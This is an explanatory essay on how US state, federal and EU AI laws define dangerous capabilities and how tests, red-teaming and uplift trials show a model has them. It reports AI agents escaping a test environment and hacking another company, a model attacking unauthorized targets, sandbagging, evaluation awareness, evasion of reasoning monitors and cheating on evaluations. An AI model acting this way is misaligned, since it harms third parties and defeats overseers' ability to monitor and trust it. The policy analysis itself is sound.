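The bill went further than Order 14110 on modification. It counted a capability "even if the hazardous capability would not manifest but for fine tuning" and other changes, provided that third-party experts made the changes to demonstrate it. This specified who would modify the model and why, which the order's word "easily" doesn't, but it set no limit on what the experts could spend. With enough fine-tuning, experts can teach a model things it didn't know before, and at some point they are demonstrating their own abilities as much as the model's.

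### Three rewrites and a veto

The California Legislature amended the clause on June 5, 2024, clarifying the item on autonomous crime. Most serious crimes require intent or some other mental state, and nobody knows whether a model can have one, so the amendment covered conduct that would be a crime if a human did it with "the necessary mental state". The model also had to hurt someone, or steal or damage property.

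A less noticed amendment changed the comparison so that the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model that did not qualify for an exemption. A model was exempt if its developer could give reasonable assurance that it lacked hazardous capabilities. Exempt models therefore became part of the baseline for judging other models. This makes sense if every exempt model is harmless. But if one developer gave its assurance in good faith and was wrong, then on a literal reading, the help its model gave would no longer count as hazardous in any other model.

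Two weeks later, the bill dropped the term "hazardous capability". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), explained that the bill had been alternating between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", each defined in terms of the other. The committee's amendments kept "critical harm" and referred throughout to a model's capability to cause or enable it. They also let cyberattacks and autonomous crimes qualify as critical harms if they caused mass casualties, which closed the gap in the hospital example.

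The committee dropped the comparison because of a problem that faces anyone who drafts one. If an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, the committee wrote, the bill might not cover it, because the person who made the model could just as easily have picked up a knife. (To be covered, the spree would also have had to cause $500 million in damage or something as grave.) Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the comparison with an exclusion for harms that come from publicly accessible information.

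It admitted that this was imperfect. Models would in effect get some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what their users post. Information on a public website might also have come from another advanced AI.

The exclusion and the comparison also measure different things. A model might coach a novice through months of failed laboratory work, spotting each mistake and suggesting what to try next. Every fact it supplies may be in a published paper. The model plainly counts under the original comparison, because the novice would have given up without it. Under the exclusion, however, its developer could argue that the information was already public. So the amendment extended the definition to cover the robot but may have excluded the tutoring model, and most people who worry about biological weapons would worry more about the tutoring model than the robot.

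The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August 2024 was narrower in several places. The model now had to cause or "materially" enable the harm. For cyberattacks, it had to conduct the attack or give "precise instructions" for conducting it. The public-information exclusion applied only to what an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models, which partly answered the committee's worry about AI-written websites. The definition no longer included the sentence about experts and fine-tuning. Instead, developers had to describe how their tests dealt with later modifications, and those tests could take safeguards into account. The final bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Between April and August, the main legal question shifted from what a skilled person could get the model to do to how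 much danger remained after the developer had taken its precautions.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states*, he warned in his veto message that smaller models could be "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. This was also a fair criticism of the capability wording, because only a covered model could have a hazardous capability under the bill. Even if Osier Mini had contained the knowledge needed to black out a city, it would not have had a hazardous capability in the legal sense. The April text had partly addressed this by covering models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, but the June amendments replaced that test with a training cost of more than $100 million.

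### The EU's comparison with other models

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The definition compares a model only with other models. It includes no list of harms, no severity threshold and no test of what the model contributes to an outcome.

Harm comes in through a separate term. The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities falls into the systemic-risk class automatically. *Legal Considerations* quotes the Act's instruction to evaluate those capabilities with "appropriate technical tools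 and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". (A compute presumption does much of the sorting in practice.)

A relative definition is attractive mainly because it doesn't go out of date. The EU only has to identify which models are among the most advanced, without predicting which abilities will be dangerous in 2030. Those models are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before, so duties to evaluate them and document the results suit them well.

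The EU definition of high-impact capabilities is a flawed test of danger because a model can stop meeting it without changing, when other models overtake it. If Osier Research could help attack a power grid this year, it will still be able to in three years, when it may be nowhere near the most advanced model. The definition also doesn't depend on the grid's defenses, which might have improved by then. Conversely, the most capable model in the world meets the definition even if it is no use to a criminal. *Legal Considerations* judges the EU definition likely much broader than either of those in Order 14110, partly because the order required a high level of performance specifically at dangerous tasks.

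### How SB 53 lost its capability definition

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations. The bill initially used an explicit test of present possession. Its July 2025 text, summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to give expert-level help with a weapon, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, commit certain crimes with limited human intervention, or evade the control of its developer or user.

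The July 2025 definition of "dangerous capability" had no severity element. Any decent coding model can assist in some kind of cyberattack, so nearly every large model would have met the definition. Its breadth mattered less than it might seem because the term had no legal effect by itself. It was one part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which added severity requirements measured in deaths and dollars.

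By September the separate term was gone. A later analysis by the same committee, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists "collapsing" it into "catastrophic risk" among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. In the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the drafters also narrowed the wording of the items they moved. Without that narrowing, the merger might have changed little, because the two definitions were already linked.

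| | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Expert-level assistance | The same |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | The same |
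| Severity | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 made the law slightly broader, but the change to the cyberattack wording made it much narrower. The July list covered a model that helps a human criminal break into a water company while the criminal directs each step, but the enacted list doesn't. The security staff found this capability in Osier Research, which "could help with" an attack. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover Osier Research unless the model could also run the attack more or less alone or evade its developer's control.

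Removing "scheme or course of conduct" also made it harder to count many small harms together. If a model carried out 100,000 small frauds against different people, with total losses of $2 billion, the July text would probably have covered them as a scheme. Under the enacted text, someone would have to argue that they were one incident.

The enacted definition also doesn't compare outcomes with and without the model, since "expert-level assistance" refers only to the quality of the help. As in SB 1047, an exclusion partly makes up for this. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from another source, as long as that source isn't itself a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model of any size. I suspect this wording treats the laboratory tutor more strictly than SB 1047 did, because months of troubleshooting help aren't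 available in a similar form anywhere.

The law now barely covers modification. The definition doesn't mention what a model could do after fine-tuning. A developer must decide for itself when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures, and changes that outsiders might make to the model matter only if they are part of a "foreseeable and material" risk.

### New York and Illinois

New York first took a different approach but ended up with the same one. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the original version required developers to report events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as autonomous behavior, stolen weights or failed safeguards, even if no such harm had occurred.

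According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with California's definitions. The definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms, and the four kinds of reportable incident match almost word for word. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

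Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modeled in significant part on the other two. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, predates final passage and has the same list of conduct and the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine found the enacted version virtually identical to California's.

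The three states attach different duties to the same definition. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and the period can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. A single definition is convenient for a company that operates in all three states, but any gap in California's definition is also in the other two laws.

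### Defining the harm instead of the capability

Legislators had reasons beyond pleasing the industry to define dangerous capabilities by the harm they could cause. Such a definition makes the law's purpose clear to the public, since people can understand 50 deaths without technical training. It also excludes the thousands of models that could help with some trivial misuse. And because it doesn't name particular technical abilities, it is less likely to become outdated when those abilities become common. The ability to "assist in a cyberattack", for example, was already common by the time it was proposed as a criterion.

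The drawback is that no laboratory can test whether a model will contribute to 51 deaths. Laboratories can measure whether a model gets into a practice network, or how far a group of novices progresses with its help. To predict deaths from those results, someone has to estimate who will have access to the model, what they will want, how good the defenses are and how many attempts will succeed. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of this kind were too unreliable to regulate by.

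Under SB 53, each developer sets its own thresholds for the capability assessment that the law requires. California therefore has several tests for present capability, each written by the company it applies to. The companies probably know more about this than the legislature does, but two developers can set different thresholds for the same ability and both comply.

A harm-based definition also takes effect late, because a model may demonstrate a dangerous ability long before anyone dies. The law may not apply then. This concern was theoretical when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and became practical less than a year later.

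### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face hack?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The technology lawyer Goli Mahdavi said in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) that hundreds of AI agents coordinated with each other, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. The incident is a clear example of two items on SB 53's list, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control.

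But developers don't have to report capabilities under SB 53. They have to report "critical safety incidents", and there are four kinds.

Two of them, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a frontier model, require a death or bodily injury. A break-in at a software company is unlikely to injure anybody, so neither fits, even though "loss of control" accurately describes the event.

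Another kind is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that the catastrophe itself has to happen, with its 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, though one could argue that a catastrophic risk partly materializes when a model escapes and attacks a company. A fall in a company's share price wouldn't count toward the $1 billion, because the law doesn't treat lost equity value as damage.

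Only the provision on deception leaves room for real argument. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could have argued that its models broke through the controls without deceiving anyone, that the incident began inside a test, and that it revealed an existing risk without increasing it. A regulator could have answered that hiding from a monitor is deception, that a test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit an escape, and that models which can do this to Hugging Face could do it to a hospital. The outcome would depend on details of the agents' behavior that OpenAI is best placed to know.

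Commentators disagree about whether the law covered the incident. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, treats the incident as outside the law and reports that Wiener considers this a mistake. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that rewrote SB 1047's definition, says it is "unclear" whether the incident met the reporting threshold. On the wording alone, she seems right. But a reporting duty this open to argument gives a less cooperative company a strong reason to stay silent.

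OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. But in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law because of the hack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards".

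The earlier drafts would have covered this incident better. The July 2025 text of SB 53 counted any loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and Hugging Face presumably had to spend money cleaning up. That text's deception provision also didn't require an increase in catastrophic risk. The original RAISE Act would probably have covered the incident too, because an autonomous attack on another company is strong evidence of increased risk even if no one gets hurt.

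The July draft would have covered the hack through its incident definition, which never used the term "dangerous capability" directly. A separate amendment in September 2025 removed that coverage by limiting some incidents to those causing actual harm to people. The amendment that removed the term therefore doesn't explain the whole problem, though both amendments shifted the law from what a model has shown it can do toward what it has already done to someone.

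### AB 1

On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would revise SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. In *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), which explains the bill, Bauer-Kahan notes that most of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from companies that chose to report them. AB 1 would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include those from the summer of 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, a requirement that would have covered Osier Research as well as the public version.

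AB 1 seems to restore the distinction between "Dangerous Capability" and "Catastrophic Risk" that SB 53 dropped, since *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the bill, discusses the two separately (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bill would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which would bring in models that the present law does not cover.

According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, to the list of catastrophic risks. Self-improvement doesn't directly injure anyone, so listing it regulates something a model can do because of what might follow. California's drafters abandoned that approach in 2024 and again in 2025. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects the legislature to fix some technical problems, so this wording may change as often as its predecessors did.

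## How a model is shown to have a capability

SB 53 lets each developer decide how to assess its own models, so the law doesn't specify what evidence proves that a model has a dangerous capability. A regulator or court applying a present test would have to decide. The parties would probably bring benchmark scores, reports from experts who tried to draw the capability out, trials comparing how people perform with and without the model, and records of what the model has done in the world.

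### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are fairly cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a high score shows only that the model completed those tasks in that setup. Someone still has to show that the tasks resemble the harm in the statute. This is easier for cyberattacks, where testers can use real break-ins on a practice network, than for biological weapons, where a correct written answer is very different from a working laboratory procedure.

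METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their capabilities in human working time, a unit that a judge could understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then has a model try each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than the humans. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

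A time horizon given in hours is less exact than it looks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law covered models with horizons above 24 hours, this estimate could not have settled whether the model was covered. The times that people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a systematic error in these times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the trend over time holds up well. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to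 5 hours.

A statute that used this measure would also have to specify the set of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

A model can fail a test of something it is able to do, so low scores prove less than high ones. *Humanity's First Exam*, a paper by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four versions of the same task. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together had 11 wrong answers. A developer who tested only the hard version would have concluded that most of these models couldn't do the task.

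Scores can also be too high if a model has seen the questions in training. Kelly and colleagues keep about 80% of their questions private for this reason, and the US government's planned cyber benchmark is classified.

### Red-teaming by experts

Red-teamers try to make a model do things it isn't supposed to do. In a capability test, a virologist might question the model for several days, or a professional hacker might give it tools and have it try to break into a copy of a company's network. One well-documented success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, with that much expert help.

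Whether this meets a present test depends on the test's wording. It would have been strong evidence under the April 2024 text of SB 1047, which covered capabilities that appeared only after experts had fine-tuned the model. It would have been weaker evidence under the weapons example in Order 14110, which was about lowering the barrier for non-experts. A novice may not recognize a wrong answer and ask again, as a virologist would. A court would therefore need the full log, including the failed attempts and any hints the experts gave.

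Red-teamers may find nothing because they didn't have enough access to the model. Outside experts usually depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If AB 1 passes, a regulator who has only the published assessment will have to take METR's judgment on self-improvement largely on trust.

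### Trials with and without the model

A trial that gives a model to one group but not another can measure what the model adds. This kind of trial comes closest to the comparison in SB 1047's original definition, which applied only to harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had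 to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the trial was closer to a test of Osier Research than of Osier Public.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished that the data were consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to 2.6 times the rate without them. There were some signs of benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

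This trial doesn't prove either that the work would be "significantly more difficult" without the models or that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated a probability of about 78% that the models raised completion of the core tasks. Civil courts usually decide facts by what is more likely than not, so a judge could find from this analysis that the models probably helped, even though the trial's main result was negative. The judge would have good reason to be careful, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and a model that helps slightly may still fall short of what the statute requires.

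Trials also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. At one stage, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the correct materials, only 12 of whom succeeded, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on work may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Bad advice from the models contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a developer couldn't rely on the 2025 trial to show that a new model lacks the capability.

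The results are very different when the work is all on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the relevant score depends on whether a statute covers what a model can do or what it enables a novice to do.

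What a test shows depends on the comparison group as much as the task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises judging whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial against an appropriate base case, which needn't be a world without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, using either a newer Claude model or an older one. Those with the newer model matched the others' eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. This design suits a law based on what a new model adds to the models already available, as the June 2024 text of SB 1047 partly was. The pilot doesn't show how much either model improves on what people can do without AI.

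### Use in the world

Ziosi (2026) reports in *Trust but Verify* that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Such an event is the harm itself, or part of it, so nobody has to argue that it resembles the harm. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI could hardly have denied that its models were able to break into another company's systems.

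An incident can still leave doubt about which model had the capability. Hundreds of agents took part in that hack, so one agent alone might have failed. If a criminal used Osier Public to break into a water company, investigators would have to separate the model's contribution from the criminal's. Evidence from real use also comes too late to prevent the first incident, and a lack of incidents is weak evidence that a model released last week lacks the capability.

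What a model has done is also different from what it tends to do. After the hack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model attacks unauthorized targets when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is good news about Astra's behavior, but it doesn't show that Astra is unable to attack such targets. The 0% figure would therefore carry little weight under a present test, which is based on what a model can do.

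### How often a model has to succeed

Statutes treat a capability as something a model either has or lacks, but a model may succeed at a task on some attempts and fail on others. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers asked each of a task's four versions four times and required all 16 answers to be right, the average fell to 86%. When one right answer out of 16 was enough, all five models scored 100%.

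Requiring consistency also makes models look further apart. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. The standard is demanding for people as well. Four people tried the original version of each task, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136 tasks, which doesn't mean that humans lack the ability to count objects such as coffee mugs.

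METR's figures also vary with the required success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Success rates can also differ widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length. On tasks that took experts 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

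The California, New York and Illinois laws don't specify how often a model must succeed to count as having a capability. A law's wording might suggest an answer. "High levels of performance", from Order 14110, seems to require some reliability, whereas occasional success could be enough for SB 1047's capability "to be used to enable" a harm. The state laws' phrase "expert-level assistance" could mean advice that is usually, or only sometimes, as good as an expert's.

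The purpose of the law is probably a better guide, because attackers can often try again. Suppose Osier Research gets into a certain kind of network on 5% of attempts. If attempts are cheap, independent and unnoticed, 50 of them give a 92% chance of at least one success. If the network locks out an intruder after three attempts, the chance is only 14%. In a biology laboratory, each failure can waste weeks of work and expensive materials, so reliability matters more. A single success rate in the statute would suit some of these harms badly. A drafter could instead ask whether the model can succeed within stated limits on attempts, time and money.

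The consistent figure is the right measure for safeguards. If Osier Public refuses 98% of requests for attack code, a patient criminal can still get the code by asking repeatedly.

### Why a result can be too low

Tests most often understate a model's capability because of weak elicitation. Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon met the consistency standard for 97.5% of groups at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% across all tasks at high effort and 8.0% with reasoning turned off. A developer could run either version of the test and truthfully report the score, so a law that relies on scores needs to specify how hard testers must try to elicit the capability.

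METR's practice is a reasonable example to follow. Before the main test, its staff try the model on a small separate set of tasks, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Afterwards, they check whether the model had enough computing budget to finish and whether it cheated, which would make its score too high.

Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because a useful model shouldn't refuse harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time in their tests, which lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, a refusal is very weak evidence that the model couldn't have done the task, so testers should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse if they can get one.

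Tools added after testing are harder to deal with, because the original test may have been good. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no web search or way to run code. A developer could test Osier Mini under the same conditions, find that it can't break into a network, and connect it to hacking software a month later. The result would no longer describe the product. A present test therefore needs a rule about when to test again. Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, with the threshold set low enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

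A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. A particular concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this before the release of GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. In the same review, it found many cases of cheating. It also asked OpenAI a list of questions to find out whether anything METR couldn't see might make the results misleading.

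This method depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing. Developers report on this problem in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to Mowshowitz's November 2026 review of the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding proves that the model hid a dangerous capability, but a developer who cites a low score as evidence that a model is safe should now also have to provide evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

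### From a test result to a standard of proof

Even a well-run test makes mistakes, and the law has to specify how much doubt is acceptable. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 5% have a dangerous capability. A test correctly flags 80% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 40 | 10 | 50 |
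| Lacks the capability | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged models, 40 have the capability, so the probability that a flagged model has it is about 30%. Most flagged models lack the capability because models without it are much more common. Of the 865 cleared models, 10 have the capability, or about 1.2%.

A standard of proof sets how sure a decision-maker must be. "More likely than not" is the usual standard in American civil cases and means a probability above 50%. "Reason to suspect" is lower, and courts generally avoid putting a number on it. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than either.

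The positive result in this example does not meet the "more likely than not" standard, because the model has only a 30% chance of having the capability. The result could well give an official reason to suspect the model, though, since the probability was 5% before the test. The official could then justify ordering further tests, but not finding that the model has the capability. A developer whose model tested negative would still have difficulty if the legal test is whether it can rule the capability out, because there is a 1.2% chance that the model has it.

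A second test can reduce the uncertainty. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, a model that both tests flag has about a 77% chance of having the capability. But if both tests flag harmless models for the same reason, such as a badly written grading rule, the second result adds almost no evidence.

If poor tools or sandbagging weaken elicitation so that the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, the probability that a cleared model is dangerous rises from 1.2% to 3.4%, and the probability that a flagged model is dangerous falls to about 17%.

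The 5% is the least reliable number in the calculation, because nobody knows what share of models has a given dangerous capability. That share also depends on which group of models is considered. With these error rates, a model that tests positive once is more likely than not to have the capability if more than one in nine models in its group has it. That is unlikely across all AI models, but quite possible among the most capable ones.

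For Osier Mini, the relevant group might be models trained on the answers of a parent that had the capability. If half of such models acquire it, one that tests positive has about an 89% chance of having the capability, and one that tests negative still has about an 18% chance. A model's ancestry can therefore be evidence under a present test, even if the statute has no past test.

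## Past possession: capabilities that were removed, blocked or passed on

In that calculation, Osier Mini's ancestry was only evidence, and a good enough test could outweigh it. Under a law that covers past possession, a model's history has legal force of its own, whatever the latest test result is.

A developer might give any of four reasons why that history should no longer count. Safeguards may now block the capability, as in Osier Public. Engineers may have trained the knowledge out of the model. The model may be a descendant, like Osier Mini, that never acquired its parent's capability. Or newer models may have overtaken it, so that a capability that alarmed officials three years ago no longer stands out. AI laws are fairly clear about blocked capabilities, conflict on descendants and overtaken models, and barely address capabilities that training has removed.

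### Capabilities behind safeguards

Executive Order 14110 covered models even if they had safeguards. Its wording, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, refers to safeguards that "attempt to prevent users from taking advantage" of unsafe capabilities. The word "attempt" makes the quality of the safeguards irrelevant, so a filter that stopped nearly all dangerous requests had the same legal effect as one that stopped half of them.

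The EU reaches the same result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the parts of the AI Act that it enforces, though they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The developer of a model in the Act's systemic-risk class may argue that the model poses no such risk, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as the reason, because in its view the model "still poses systemic risks" that someone has to keep assessing and reducing. The developer can, however, count the safeguards toward its duty to reduce those risks.

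The April 2024 text of SB 1047 had a similar arrangement (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). A developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability had to write a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that it would not produce a model with such a capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from one. A developer could therefore comply by using safeguards, but the bill would still cover the model.

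This seems right for a law that mainly requires developers to manage a risk. If a filter took Osier Public out of the regulated class, nobody would have a legal duty to maintain the filter. The company could loosen it after customers complained, and a thief who stole the weights would get the model without it. Disability law can make an exception for glasses partly because nobody else gains by taking them off.

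The argument is much weaker for a ban. A company can't comply with a ban by installing good safeguards unless the ban takes them into account, as recent EU legislation does. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which has applied since December 2, covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images "without requiring significant technical modification", but only if the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably. An image generator with the underlying ability can therefore stay on the market if its safeguards work. The safeguards must allow for foreseeable misuse and correct any misuse that the company observes or hears about.

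Under EU law, safeguards now affect what is banned from sale but not who must manage a risk. A drafter could reasonably use both rules in one statute, provided each clause states which applies.

### Knowledge that training has removed

Suppose Osier's engineers go beyond refusals and try to remove the model's ability to attack networks. Researchers call this unlearning, which is further training meant to destroy particular knowledge and leave the rest intact.

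Under Order 14110, a model whose dangerous capability had been removed would still have counted if the capability was easy to restore, because the order covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous performance. The order's sentence on safeguards doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that the unsafe capability is still there.

The EU's systemic-risk class depends on how advanced a model is overall. A model that loses one dangerous skill but keeps its other abilities is about as advanced as before, so unlearning could make Osier much safer without changing its classification.

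Experiments can measure how easily a removed capability comes back. After unlearning, a model may do no better than guessing on questions about the forgotten subject, either because the knowledge is gone or because the model has only stopped showing it. To tell the difference, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the others in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). The facts were independent, so relearning some should not have helped with the rest if the knowledge had been removed. But the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

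Later work was no more encouraging about the standard methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested leading techniques for removing harmful knowledge against 11 kinds of attack. Five of these worked only through the model's inputs, and six altered its weights or internal activity. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and a full training run has many thousands.)

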